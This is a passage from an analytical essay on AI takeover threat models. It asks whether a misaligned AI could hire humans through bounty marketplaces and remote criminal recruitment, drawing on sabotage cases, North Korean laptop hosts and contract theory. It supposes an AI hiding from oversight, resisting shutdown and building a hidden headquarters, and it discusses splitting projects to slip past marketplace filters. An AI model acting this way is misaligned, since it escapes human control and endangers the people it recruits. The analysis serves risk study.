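People seem to be behind most of the other listings too. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks advertised at the end of May, all but one on RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labeled "human," 72 had an agent or bot label, and 31 were labeled "other." The 72 with an agent or bot label came from only 20 display names. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings.

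The share of listings posted by software was 33 percent in February and 9 percent in May, but these figures do not show that the share fell, because they were measured differently. The February figure comes from login channels, and the May figure comes from labels that users or the platform assign and outsiders cannot verify. All 99 of the software-posted listings in February were labeled "human," so a worker who relied on the label would not have known that a program had posted the job.

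Requesters had already canceled 404 of the 779 tasks when YeckehZaare collected them. Two rival marketplaces were nearly empty. Human Pages had one listing and GoHireHumans had none. At a second check in August, Human Pages had none and GoHireHumans had four.

The light traffic is a smaller obstacle for a misaligned AI than it may appear, since a payer can post as many jobs as it likes and would probably get plenty of applications. Nonpayment could be a bigger obstacle. Workers can't tell an honest payer from one that will vanish, so each worker who goes unpaid makes the next agent's offer less believable, even if that agent intends to pay.

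### Splitting a project into harmless-looking tasks

Another listing that Pérez Colomé found offered €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. It gave no reason for the task, but someone did it. People will evidently do odd things for small sums without knowing the reason, at least when the job looks harmless.

This makes it possible to split a project into innocent-looking pieces and give each to a different unwitting worker, as Krook, Mehta and Deshkumar all fear. No single worker would have much to report. But keeping workers ignorant has considerable drawbacks for the payer.

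The payer has to specify everything in advance, because a worker who doesn't know what a job is for can't correct bad instructions. People who do know the purpose routinely correct them, often without telling anyone. An employee sent to photograph a loading dock for a planned delivery would mention that the gate is too narrow for the truck, but a stranger told only to photograph the dock would just send the photograph.

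Every piece also needs checking. Of the tasks that YeckehZaare examined, 37 percent asked for photographs and 31 percent for something that identified the worker. Listings that asked for more proof had slightly fewer applications, but the difference disappeared once YeckehZaare accounted for how long each listing had been up. A photograph shows only what the worker pointed the camera at, and it may be old or fake, so an AI that could easily look through thousands of photographs would still have to trust them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists authenticating workers' evidence without invasive surveillance among the problems that such marketplaces have yet to solve.

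A project that needs every one of its tasks to succeed can easily fail even if each task is likely to succeed. If there are 20 tasks and each has an independent 95 percent chance of success, the whole project has a 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, chance. Hiring two people for every task raises that to about 95 percent, but it doubles both the wages and the number of people who have seen part of the project. The gain also depends on the two workers failing for unrelated reasons, and they would both fail if their instructions were wrong.

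Finally, someone has to put the pieces together, and whoever does so has to see the whole. When the pieces are information, the AI can do this itself. Fifty people could each photograph one street, and software could assemble the map. Physical pieces are harder because a person has to fit them together in one place. Suppose an AI wants a small server room. One worker can measure the floor, another can collect the cables and a third can sign for the racks. But the electrician needs to know how much power all the equipment will draw, and whoever switches it on will see that it is a server room.

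Discovering that the project is a server room would do no harm, since a server room isn't suspicious, but for the same reason the payer gained very little by splitting the work. Splitting would be most useful when the finished product is plainly dangerous, but then the person who assembles it is the one most likely to work out what it is. The payer would need a robot for that step, or a worker who knows what the product is.

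Hired workers can also respond too slowly. In the TaskRabbit test, the worker answered the last puzzle within about five minutes, which was too late. A project with 20 pieces that depend on one another would involve many more such waits.

A marketplace may be able to see every part of a project that is split among workers who each see only one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that filters on these sites need to consider combinations of harmless-looking steps. Mehta and Deshkumar's seven rules apply to one listing at a time, so they would miss a project whose parts each looked harmless.

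### What the marketplaces can supply

For isolated legal errands, these marketplaces offer most of what an AI without a body would need. It can pay someone in a distant city about $25 to take a photograph or deliver a package, often without the worker knowing that the payer is a program. At that price, a million dollars would pay for 40,000 errands. RentAHuman's visible listings had filled 295 places in about two weeks, so nobody has seen a marketplace of this kind handle such volume. The site would also find it hard to overlook a single customer placing that many orders.

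Work that lasts for years has different requirements from one-off tasks. Someone who looks after servers, for example, has to hold the keys and come in at night when the cooling fails. About a fifth of the listings in YeckehZaare's sample asked for work, availability or evidence on more than one occasion, but that figure doesn't measure how many workers came back. Luna found long-term staff through ordinary job interviews, and a real company backed the contracts.

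The marketplaces also supply individuals who have never met rather than teams, and neither study shows a group of them learning to work together. Skilled people are available for some jobs (Liteplo mentions photography, security audits and software testing), but a payer that hires them one task at a time still has to do all the planning.

The studies contain very little evidence on whether people would accept danger or knowingly break the law. Some people applied for work that should have looked dishonest. A $15 listing for bulk account creation drew 87 applications, and 72 people applied for a job connected with the scheme to pose as someone else at work. They applied in public, on a site that had their profiles, for jobs with little physical risk.

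## Crimes commissioned by payers who never meet the workers

People also take criminal jobs from strangers by message. Since 2022, payers working for Russia have hired people online to burn warehouses and damage railways across Europe. Gangs order shootings in much the same way, and North Korean programmers have found Americans to host their laptops.

In most of these cases the worker never met the payer and often did not know who it was. An AI payer would look much the same to the worker, who would see a name on a screen, an offer of money and a request for proof that the job was done.

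### The Leyton warehouse fire

Late on 20 March 2024, a fire damaged two warehouses on an industrial estate in Leyton, east London. The firms inside shipped goods to Ukraine, including humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment. The judge's sentencing remarks in the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025) describe how the job passed from person to person:

1. Wagner, which the Russian leadership had by then taken under its direct control, ordered the attack.
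2. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old cocaine dealer in Leicester, took the job. He had made contact with Wagner online nine months earlier.
3. Earl offered it to Jake Reeves, a 22-year-old in south London who had a job at Gatwick airport and a ketamine habit.
4. Reeves passed it to Nii Mensah, a friend from college who was off work with a leg injury.
5. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose, who lived nearby, and Ugnius Asmena, who was 19 and effectively homeless. Asmena found a driver through his mother.

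Only Earl knew what the fire was for. The others knew they were committing arson, so unlike Saunders's wife they were not innocent agents, but they did not know who wanted it done or why. Reeves said someone online had told him the target was a "bad person."

Mensah and Rose did the job poorly. Security cameras recorded them at the scene, where Rose dropped a large knife. A lorry driver parked beside the warehouse tried to put the fire out. Flats stood five meters from the warehouse wall, and sixty firefighters fought the fire. Nobody was hurt, and the damage came to about £1.3 million.

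Mensah streamed the fire live to Earl and soon asked for his money. According to Mensah, Reeves had offered him £20,000. Reeves expected £8,000 for himself. But Earl's contacts at Wagner criticized the clumsy work and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Earl told a psychiatrist that he received €5,000 in cryptocurrency, and there is no evidence that Mensah received anything.

If Wagner paid only €5,000 for the fire, the damage was about 300 times that amount. The full cost must have been higher, because someone spent months dealing with Earl and probably with other recruits who did nothing.

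Wagner's contacts then turned Earl's attention to a wine shop and a restaurant in Mayfair owned by a Russian dissident. The plans came to include kidnapping the owner. This time the contacts wanted to approve the time and place of any fire in advance.

Two of the people Earl approached may never have meant to help. The judge accepted that Reeves, who had not been paid for the first fire, may have hoped to trick Earl into handing over that money. Ashton Evans, a 19-year-old who bought cocaine from Earl, agreed to arrange the attack for £25,000. He later told police he had only been pretending, to get a refund on bad drugs, but the judge found that he had encouraged Earl and hoped to profit. Earl had only their messages to go on, so he would have struggled to tell whether they meant to help or just wanted money they thought he owed them.

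Police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire and Reeves and Mensah the following week. The arrests ended the Mayfair plot, which the judge thought would very likely have gone ahead otherwise. Police arrested Evans in May and the last two men in August. The sentences, including time on supervised release, ranged from 8 years for Asmena to 23 for Earl. No Russian national was at risk of capture. Ten days after the London fire, someone burned a warehouse in Spain that belonged to one of the same firms.

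### How many attacks, and who carried them out

The Leyton fire is one of 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 in a dataset kept by the think tank GLOBSEC and the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research foundation. Poland had 31, the most of any country, according to ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026).

Other counts differ because they include different things. Burrows (2026) reports in *A man who set fire to homes linked to Starmer* that the Associated Press has tracked at least 192 attacks, including cyberattacks. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, cites a much narrower count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which found 2 incidents of arson or serious sabotage in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. ACLED (2025), which maps political violence, labels events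 "suspected Russian activity" without attributing them to Russia.

ICCT has identified 172 people who took part. About 95 percent had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and money was the main motive. The largest group came from former Soviet states, especially Ukraine, and lived in Europe. Most of this group were in their thirties, forties or fifties, and many were unemployed or in debt. Of the 172, 44 had a criminal record, and 25 were 21 or younger, including 11 under 18.

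About half of the 172 people traveled to another country for the job, mostly for a few hundred euros each. The 26 with clear pro-Kremlin views often received several thousand euros, which ICCT attributes to their willingness to attempt more sophisticated attacks.

ICCT counts Earl's group among these believers, but the judge, who had read Earl's messages, concluded that his main motive was greed and that his pro-Russian talk may have been role play. An AI payer might have no cause to offer, but if the judge was right, it could still have hired Earl.

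Roughly 90 percent of the 172 people acted with at least one other person. A payer who hires one recruit may therefore also get the recruit's friends, as Wagner did in Leyton, and any of them can tell others about the crime.

The May 2025 fires in London show how hard it can be to decide which cases belong in these counts. Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old Ukrainian, attacked a car and two homes linked to Prime Minister Keir Starmer. Burrows describes how a Russian-speaking handler first paid him to put up anti-Islam posters and graffiti, then offered him more money for the fires. Lavrynovych told the court that the handler also threatened him. One of the videos he sent as proof lasted seconds, and another showed little besides darkness. The handler complained that the press had not noticed.

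A jury convicted Lavrynovych in June 2026. He never received the money for the fires, and the police never publicly identified the handler. The head of counterterrorism policing said the police had no evidence that a state was behind the attacks, while the retired commander who oversaw the early investigation thought the methods closely resembled those of Russian intelligence.

The datasets are less helpful on how often such jobs fail. The first ICCT-GLOBSEC report, as cited by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, covered 110 incidents up to July 2025 and classed 89 as successful and 21, or 19 percent, as foiled. But the standard for "successful" seems low, since the Leyton fire would meet it even though the people who ordered it were unhappy with it. The number of foiled plots could also be significantly higher, according to the report, because intelligence services keep some of them secret.

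The arrest rate may be lower than the court cases suggest, and none of these counts measures it. ICCT's count of 172 people is about 1.1 per incident, although nine in ten of them worked with someone else. Some took part in several incidents. Police in Serbia, for example, arrested 11 people linked to a series of provocations in France and Germany. Even so, many incidents probably have no known culprit.

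Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and ICCT notes that the authorities rarely identify the people responsible. ICCT lists only 15 German incidents over four years. If Russia was behind even a tenth of the 320, that would be 32 in one year, more than twice ICCT's four-year count.

Data on hired saboteurs largely omit unsolved cases. Many incidents become public only when an investigation ends, so an arsonist whom nobody catches may not appear in any dataset. This makes hired saboteurs look more likely to be arrested than they are. Foiled plots that are kept secret bias the figures the other way, by making the payers look more successful, and there is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

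Some saboteurs get away. In November 2025, three Ukrainians blew up railway track in eastern Poland and went straight back to Belarus. But one of them reportedly had a long-standing relationship with Russian intelligence, and all three could return to a friendly country, a refuge that a payer with money but no state could not have offered.

### Violence sold as a service

Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls attacks that criminals carry out to order "violence as a service". Its *Decoding the EU's most threatening criminal networks* (2026) describes four roles. An instigator orders the violence, usually from elsewhere. A recruiter finds someone to do it, an enabler handles the logistics, and a perpetrator carries it out. The perpetrators are increasingly minors with no criminal background.

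Europol set up a task force on the problem in April 2025. Its investigators have since linked minors to at least 10 contract killings in Western Europe, according to *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (Katersky, Pezenik and colleagues, 2026). Europol has seen offers of €3,000 to €40,000 in Sweden, but the young people often never get the money, particularly if the police catch them. Andy Kraag, who leads the task force, says most are caught because they have no idea what they are doing.

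In March 2025 in Stockholm, a 16-year-old who wanted to pay off a debt shot and killed another 16-year-old, who was not the intended target. Police found the shooter within an hour, a few hundred feet away, waiting for a taxi with the gun still in his jacket. A court sentenced him to nine and a half years.

The payers are harder to reach. Of the task force's first 193 arrests, 84 were of recruiters, 63 of perpetrators, 40 of enablers and only 6 of instigators, according to TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network*. One instigator can order many attacks, so the low number doesn't prove that instigators are safe from arrest. Recruiters were the largest group, so police often reach the middlemen a distant payer depends on. By April 2026 the total had risen to 280 arrests, according to AP's *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026).

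Europol says that criminal networks in general replace arrested members easily, but it attributes much of their staying power to family ties and long friendships, which hired strangers don't have. Of the 821 networks it considered most threatening in 2024, 76 percent were no longer on its list by the end of 2025. Those that left were more often loosely organized, while the 198 that remained tended to be older and more hierarchical. A network can leave the list because Europol reassessed it, so this is an imperfect measure of survival. Still, the pattern suggests that a payer could keep finding new gunmen and fail to keep an organization together.

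### Laptop hosts for North Korean workers

Some remote payers need only a person with a spare room. Thousands of North Korean programmers hold jobs at American companies under false or stolen identities, and Fortune (2025) cites a United Nations estimate that this brings in up to $600 million a year. American employers usually send new remote workers a laptop, so someone in the United States has to receive it and keep it running to make the programmer appear to be there.

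Christina Chapman did this at her home in Arizona. Agents seized more than 90 laptops when they searched it in October 2023, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). She had been helping the North Koreans since October 2020. A court ordered her to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged them.

Kejia Wang, of New Jersey, supervised at least five other hosts, who together kept hundreds of computers. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes that group. The department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes the smaller operations of Erick Prince and Matthew Knoot.

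| Host | Period | Paid to the host | Revenue from the scheme | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 2020 to 2023 | $176,850 | over $17 million | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and four others | 2021 to 2024 | nearly $700,000 in total | over $5 million | 108 and 92 months for the Wangs |
| Erick Prince | 2020 to 2024 | $89,000 | over $943,000 | 18 months |
| Matthew Knoot | 2022 to 2023 | $15,100 | over $250,000 | 18 months |

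The hosts cost little to hire. Chapman made about $59,000 a year and Prince about $21,000, both well under the $80,000 a year used earlier for someone looking after a building full of servers. Others accepted much less. The Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes three men who let overseas workers use their identities and hosted the laptops. Alexander Travis, who was a soldier at the time, received at least $51,397. Audricus Phagnasay received at least $3,450, and a court later ordered him to forfeit $681,926, nearly 200 times as much.

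These arrangements lasted from about one to four years, while the Leyton arsonists worked for one night and Earl was in custody three weeks later. A fire brings the police within minutes, but nobody has an obvious reason to report a laptop in a spare bedroom, and the employer is getting at least some work done. The programmer can also tell right away if the host has unplugged the laptop, and so has much less reason to worry about unseen shirking than someone who hires an arsonist or a night guard.

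The convicted hosts may not be typical. Prosecutors have more reason to pursue large, long-running schemes, so this group probably excludes hosts who gave up after a month. It also excludes hosts who haven't been found, some of whom may have hosted for longer than Prince. Not all of the hosts were dealing with strangers. Kejia Wang went to China twice in 2023 to meet people about the scheme, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean.

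Still, this is the closest known case to the second job on the list of what a misaligned AI might need, which is keeping equipment housed and running. A server building would be harder to run than a shelf of laptops, but the hosts knew they were helping with a fraud and did it for years, for less than many legal jobs pay.

### Whether a payer can afford the failures

Remote payers find recruits cheaply, but the work is uneven and many recruits are arrested. This may be a weak way to operate. Smart (2026) argues in *Putin's Sabotage Network Runs on Cash. That Is Also Its Weakness* that relying on local criminals gives Russia only fragile reach. The Leyton case supports this. Wagner's best-known recruit in Britain managed one badly executed fire, fell out with his workers over money and went to prison before he could carry out the attack in Mayfair.

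The opposing view is that even failed attacks serve Russian aims by creating fear and using up security resources, as Kinga Redlowska, a researcher at RUSI, says in The Times' *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026). Recruits are also easy to replace. A Cuban-born dance instructor in Russia enlisted at least a dozen people for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024, according to UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*.

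ICCT describes payers who tried again. In September 2024, one network sent two pairs of people to burn the same manufacturer's equipment in Lithuania. The second pair could not light it, and the network sent someone else to assess the damage. After another failed arson, the handlers offered the job to different people. ICCT concludes that the campaign has not let up. It knows of only twelve incidents from the second half of 2025 and early 2026, but cases take so long to surface that the trend is unclear from this count.

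The recruits are unreliable, but Russia can replace them. Whether their unreliability makes the method weak depends on how a failure affects the payer. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads the authorities to the payer and stops it for good with probability q. The payer's chance of succeeding before it is stopped is p / (p + (1 − p)q).

In a hypothetical case where one attempt in four succeeds and only 1 percent of failures stop the payer, the payer eventually succeeds about 97 percent of the time. If 30 percent of failures stop the payer, the chance falls to about 53 percent. Both figures assume that recruits never run out and that the target never improves its defenses. Wages hardly matter in this example, because four attempts at €5,000 each cost €20,000, which is trivial for a state and affordable for many criminals.

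A failed job carries almost no risk for Russia, because British police cannot make arrests there. Its campaign continued even after a British judge publicly named Wagner as the client in the Leyton case. Instigators of gang violence who live abroad have a weaker form of the same protection. A misaligned AI would have this protection only if its servers were somewhere that nobody could or would switch them off. If discovery meant a shutdown, the AI could not accept failures as readily as Russia does, however little it cared about the people it hired.

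Redlowska's argument also applies only to payers who gain from fear and publicity. Lavrynovych's handler was annoyed that nobody had written about the fires. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario would benefit from that lack of coverage, since they need to go unnoticed for years while they build up their headquarters. An AI trying to frighten people or tie up the police would be closer to Russia's position.

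Laptop hosts are harder to treat as expendable than arsonists. An arsonist's arrest deprives the payer of one worker, whom it may not have paid, but when agents searched Chapman's home, the North Koreans lost more than 90 laptops at once, along with the jobs that depended on them. The wider scheme could survive this loss because it had hosts in many other places. If a misaligned AI kept most of its servers in one building and they were seized, it could not replace them by hiring another caretaker.

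## Keeping a bargain that no court will enforce

A courier who delivers a parcel and isn't paid can complain to the marketplace or sue the customer. The men who burned the Leyton warehouse could do neither when Wagner apparently refused to pay them in full. A payer also can't complain or sue when a recruit takes the money for a crime and disappears.

Suppose a job is worth 150 to the payer, costs the worker 60 in effort, expenses and risk, and carries a wage of 100. If both sides keep the deal, the payer gains 50 and the worker gains 40. But one side has to go first, and the other can then gain more by cheating. A worker paid in advance gains 40 by doing the job but 100 by disappearing, and a payer who already has the finished work gains 50 by paying but 150 by refusing.

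Two people who foresee this will not make the deal, even though it would benefit both. Raising the wage doesn't help, because a worker paid in advance still saves 60 by vanishing, and a payer who owes the money afterward gains more by refusing to pay.

Strangers do sometimes carry out one-off crimes for each other. Some workers are honest or naive, and others hope that the first job will lead to more. Mensah helped burn the warehouse before asking for his money. A payer may occasionally find people like him, but would be rash to rely on them.

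### When both sides expect more work

The calculation changes if more jobs will follow, because anyone who cheats now loses the gains from the later ones. Economists call a deal a self-enforcing contract if both sides keep it for that reason, without a court. Let v be the value of each job to the payer, w the wage, c the worker's cost, and d the weight each side gives to the next period relative to the present one. Assume that the relationship ends permanently if either side cheats and that neither side has anyone else to deal with.

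A gain of 1 in every later period is then worth d + d² + d³ and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d). A worker who receives the wage in advance keeps working if

c ≤ [d/(1 − d)](w − c).

The left side is what the worker would save by vanishing, and the right side is what the worker would lose. A payer who pays afterwards honors the debt if

w ≤ [d/(1 − d)](v − w).

The table again uses v = 150, w = 100 and c = 60. If d reflects only the chance of another job, it also determines how many jobs the two sides can expect on average.

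| d | Expected jobs, counting this one | Worker's future gains (60 saved by vanishing) | Payer's future gains (100 saved by refusing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 360 | 450 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 93 | 117 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 17 | 21 |

The threshold for keeping the bargain is d = c/w, or 0.6, for the worker and d = w/v, or about 0.67, for the payer. Both sides would therefore cheat at d = 0.3 and keep their word at d = 0.9, which is well above both thresholds.

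Anything that makes the next job less likely, including the risk of arrest, lowers d, so d is probably lower for an arsonist than for someone who hosts laptops.

Splitting the wage helps at middling values of d. At d = 0.5, the deal fails if the payer pays everything in advance or everything afterwards, but it holds if the payer pays 70 first and 30 on completion. The worker then spends 60 to collect 30 and keep a relationship worth 40, which is slightly better than vanishing after the first payment. The payer could save 30 by refusing the second payment but would lose 50. Splitting works down to d = c/v = 0.4. Below that, no wage or split can sustain the deal, because the two sides' combined future gains are too small to outweigh the temptation to cheat.

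The same calculation gives the bribe a rival would need to offer to make the worker abandon the job. At d = 0.9, a worker who already has the wage expects 360 from later jobs and has to spend 60 to get it, so the rival must offer more than 300, which is three times the wage. At d = 0.7, about 34 is enough. A rival can also offer something other than money, as when a prosecutor offers a shorter sentence.

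### The last job

Suppose both sides know that the tenth job will be the last. A worker paid for it in advance has no reason to do it. Both sides can foresee this, so the prospect of a tenth job gives the worker no reason to do the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job. Real people rarely reason that far, and an uncertain end date avoids the problem for the earlier jobs, but nothing in the model stops the worker from taking the last wage and skipping the job.

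This suggests that a decisive final operation is the hardest thing for a payer to buy, though that is an inference from the model, not a finding about actual hired forces. An AI could keep guards at a server building for years because each guard wants next month's wage. If it then asked them to defend the building against soldiers, they would have to consider that they might be dead or in prison next month, and that the AI might not need guards if it won. Karnofsky's AIs promise their human helpers better treatment, but they would have to provide it when they needed those helpers least.

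The inference is weaker if only the payer knows that the job is the last, because the worker then expects more work and behaves accordingly. A payer might be able to keep this from someone hired for a delivery or a routine repair, but people it asks to fight a government will probably guess that the arrangement is about to change.

### Rehiring as the reward

Governments that hire military companies can go to court, but courts are little use if the contract is vague and nobody can prove what happened in a war zone. *How Blackwater Takes Uncle Sam for a Ride* (Fahn and Hadjer, 2014) models a state in this position. The state can do a military task itself, hire a company to do it or leave it undone.

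If the state hires the company, the company chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success. Effort costs it ke²/2, where k measures how expensive effort is. The state learns only whether the task succeeded. It can pay a bonus b after a success but can't fine the company after a failure. The company therefore chooses e = b/k, where a little more effort would cost as much as it adds to the expected bonus.

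If a success is worth D more to the state than a failure, effort of D/k would produce the largest total gain. To get that much effort, the state would have to offer a bonus of D, which is everything it gains from success. It does better by offering half of D and accepting half the effort, at least when the company's fixed costs are low.

Suppose that D = 100, k = 125 and a failure is worth nothing. A bonus of 100 gives an 80 percent chance of success but leaves the state with nothing, while a bonus of 50 gives a 40 percent chance and leaves it with 20 on average. The state therefore offers the smaller bonus, knowing that the job is more likely to fail. Fahn and Hadjer show that a state may hire contractors on these terms even when its own troops would do better, because voters mind a failure less when contractors are responsible.

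The bonus in this model isn't cash. Fahn and Hadjer found no evidence that contracts officially tie pay to success, so they treat the reward as the prospect of another contract on generous terms. The company has to believe that the state will deliver it. The state's promise is credible only if

b ≤ δ × (value of continuing with the company − value of the best alternative),

where δ is the weight on the next period, like d above. Fahn and Hadjer find two thresholds for δ. Above the higher one, the state can offer the bonus it would like to. Between them it still hires the company but can't credibly promise enough, so it gets less effort. Below the lower one it doesn't hire at all.

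In the invented example, if the state's best alternative is worth nothing, the state can credibly promise the bonus of 50 only when δ is at least about 0.71. When δ is 0.6, it can promise at most about 17, and the company succeeds 13 percent of the time.

A state with a good army of its own can easily drop a mercenary company, so the company has less reason to trust it and works less hard. By the same logic, an AI's promise to pay human workers would be most believable if it had no robots, and would become less believable as its robots improved.

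All of this is theory, and there is little evidence that governments reward good work in this way. Fahn and Hadjer point out that military companies often win contracts without competitive bidding, but favoritism would produce the same pattern. Blackwater's history fits their argument poorly. After its staff killed 17 Iraqi civilians in 2007, it lost its American government contracts in Iraq but won new ones in Afghanistan. If a company can perform that badly and still get work, the prospect of being rehired can't be much of an incentive to do good work.

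Fahn and Hadjer also suggest that a poor state could offer a company a share of its natural resources once the war is over. This would give the company its own reason to win the final battle, which might ease the problem of the last job. But the company would still have to trust the government to hand over that share.

### Threats in place of future business

In *The client's struggle to control private military companies effectively*, Daumann (2023) compares Wagner in Syria with Gurkha Security Guards in Sierra Leone and concludes that a client needs an effective military or economic threat to make a private military company behave well. Besides adverse selection and moral hazard, Daumann considers supply-induced demand, in which a supplier creates a need for its own services, as a guard company might by exaggerating the danger.

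Two cases can't establish a general rule, but the conclusion agrees with the arithmetic. If a worker who cheats suffers a penalty P, a worker paid in advance will keep the deal when c ≤ [d/(1 − d)](w − c) + P. At d = 0.3, where the original deal collapsed, a penalty of 43 would save it. With a penalty of at least 60, even a one-time job with no prospect of further work would hold. A state with an army and police can impose far larger penalties.

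A payer that has only money can threaten to stop paying, but the worker would lose no more than the future wages already included in the model. The payer could also threaten to report the worker's crimes. This threat is riskier for a payer that needs to stay hidden, because a frightened worker may go to the police first.

A client can also mistake a long quiet period for control. *Private Military Companies in the Foreign and Security Policy* (Giedraitis, 2020) examined Russia's use of such companies between 2014 and 2019 and found that the Kremlin had faced only one of the problems that principal-agent theory predicts. This was agency slack, which roughly means that the hired side departs from what the client wants. The Russian company Wagner mutinied in 2023. A company's tolerable behavior over several years of steady contracts is weak evidence of what it will do when it doubts that the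 contracts will continue.

### The Italian condotta

Italian cities had several centuries to work on these problems. From the mid-thirteenth century, many hired mercenary captains, called *condottieri*, under a written contract called a *condotta*. *The golden age of mercenaries* (Leeson and Piano, 2020) describes one that Florence made in 1363 with two captains, Ugo di Melichin and Ermanno di Vinden. The captains were to provide 1,000 mounted men, 800 of them "well armed", each with a horse worth at least eight florins, and would receive 150 florins a month.

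The cities had laws and judges, but they could not easily enforce a judgment against a captain who broke his contract, because he commanded much of the city's armed force. They therefore tried to make cheating less attractive. Brauer, in *Private Military Companies from Renaissance Italy to Modern Day Afghanistan*, describes how each round of disputes made the contracts more detailed, until they ran to thousands of words and included clauses on loyalty and binding arbitration.

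Some cities took security in advance. Feral Jundi's *Books* (2011), a blog post about a history by Brauer and Hubert van Tuyll, reports the historian Daniel Waley's findings from 20 contracts made between 1253 and 1301. Six of the 11 contracts from Bologna included a bond that guaranteed good behavior. Florence's military code of 1337 required foreign soldiers to have a guarantor in case of fraud, according to Caferro's *The Florentine Army in the Age of the Companies of Adventure* (2017). A bond or a guarantor has the same effect as the penalty P, provided that the city can collect.

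The code also combined regular pay with inspections. Soldiers received their wages at the beginning of each month, and two days later officials checked the men and their equipment against a written list. Each cavalryman had to have a horse worth 30 florins and each captain one worth 50. The officials deducted fines for missing or inadequate equipment from the soldiers' pay. A soldier who collected his wages and left could cheat the city out of about a month's pay, far less than the price of a whole campaign.

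Inspecting officials could value a horse but could not tell whether its rider would charge. As Brauer puts it, a payer that can't readily observe what it is paying for has to find an observable proxy, and an impressive parade of men and horses was a poor guide to the men's willingness to fight. Bonuses helped a little because they rewarded acts that everyone could see, such as being the first man over a city wall, which might earn double pay.

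Florence also limited the harm any single captain could do to it. In its war against the pope in the 1370s, it relied mostly on small contingents, for fear of what would happen if a large one deserted. A few years earlier it had hired three German captains, each with at least 170 lances (units of three men).

Historians disagree about how well reputation worked. Leeson and Piano think it worked badly, because mercenaries cared mostly about the near future and were hard to monitor. They cite the historian Michael Mallett's judgment that a captain rarely served the same city for two contracts in a row. Captains also sought offers from the enemy and got the two sides to bid against each other.

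Caferro's evidence from Florentine payrolls is hard to reconcile with Mallett's judgment. Of the 40 mercenary captains serving Florence in mid-1351, 22 had worked for the city before. The figures were 63 of 94 in 1369 and 33 of 45 in 1376. Contracts lasted only four to six months, which let officials drop captains who performed poorly, but good ones could expect to be rehired.

Caferro is probably right that rehiring was common in Florence, because payroll records are better evidence about the city than a general remark about Italy. But rehiring may not have kept the captains honest, since a city that needs soldiers may take back bad ones. Leeson and Piano argue that rulers put up with treacherous foreign mercenaries because armed citizens were more likely to overthrow a ruler (though one mercenary captain, Francesco Sforza, did become Duke of Milan in 1450). A ruler who feared his own citizens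 would have kept rehiring mercenaries however badly they behaved.

Individual careers support both views. In 1364 the English captain John Hawkwood led a Pisan army to the walls of Florence, and the Florentines bribed his company and a German one to save the city. Hawkwood was one of the few who refused the money. He gained a reputation for honesty, and Florence later tried repeatedly to hire him. The German captain Gottfried Roher worked for Florence for 20 years on successive short contracts, but in 1354 he left and joined a roving company that extorted a large payment from the city.

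### What an unidentified payer can offer

Florence could demand a guarantor because it had offices, prisons and a permanent address. A payer who is only a name on a screen has much less power to demand one.

A recruit who will burn a warehouse for a few hundred euros doesn't have the money to post a bond, and would be foolish to send it to a stranger. The payer can instead pay part of the wage in advance, as in the 70/30 split, but then the payer takes on the risk. A guarantor would have to be someone the payer could hold responsible. Reeves brought in his friend Mensah, which helped to find a worker but gave Wagner nobody it could punish when the job went badly.

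Inspection and regular pay are more promising for some kinds of work. If the AI hires someone to look after a room of servers, it can check that the servers are running, pay weekly and stop paying if they shut down. It never risks more than a week's wages, though it could still lose the machines. Weekly pay doesn't help with a one-night job like arson, and cameras can't show in advance whether a guard will stay when soldiers arrive.

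An anonymous payer has a harder time building a reputation than Hawkwood did, who was known throughout Italy. Even if it pays on time under the same false name for years, people who committed crimes for it can't recommend it publicly without incriminating themselves, and new recruits can't easily check private recommendations. Using one name for many jobs also gives investigators a way to connect the jobs.

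An anonymous payer can cheat under one name and come back under another, so concern for its reputation may not restrain it much either. In the model, a payer who cheats loses all future business. But where applicants far outnumber jobs, as on RentAHuman, a payer could replace a cheated worker the same day. Workers who understand this will want more of their money in advance, and a payer that agrees has less protection against workers who take the money and disappear.

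Escrow keeps the wage out of both sides' hands during the job, but someone still has to decide whether the worker did it. If the payer decides, as on RentAHuman, and gets a refund after rejecting the work, it can still save 100 by lying. If the worker decides, they will always say they did the job.

The decision therefore has to go to someone who can check whether the task was done. In Fahn and Hadjer's model, the state and the company can both see whether a task succeeded, but they can't prove it to an outsider such as an escrow holder. A news report can confirm that a warehouse burned down, but not that this worker set the fire. Software can release money automatically when it receives a particular record, but a person or a sensor still has to supply the record. Digital results, such as whether a server is running, are the easiest to verify this way, but for those jobs a payer can already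 protect itself by paying weekly.

Both sides also have to trust the holder. Suppose it charges a fee of 5 for holding each wage of 100. Stealing one wage brings in as much as 20 honest deals, so honesty is more profitable only if the holder expects a long run of future business. If the work is illegal, the holder can't advertise openly for that business or complain to the police when someone robs it. It also has to learn enough about each job to judge whether the worker did it, which makes it a witness to each crime.

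## How hired forces perform under danger

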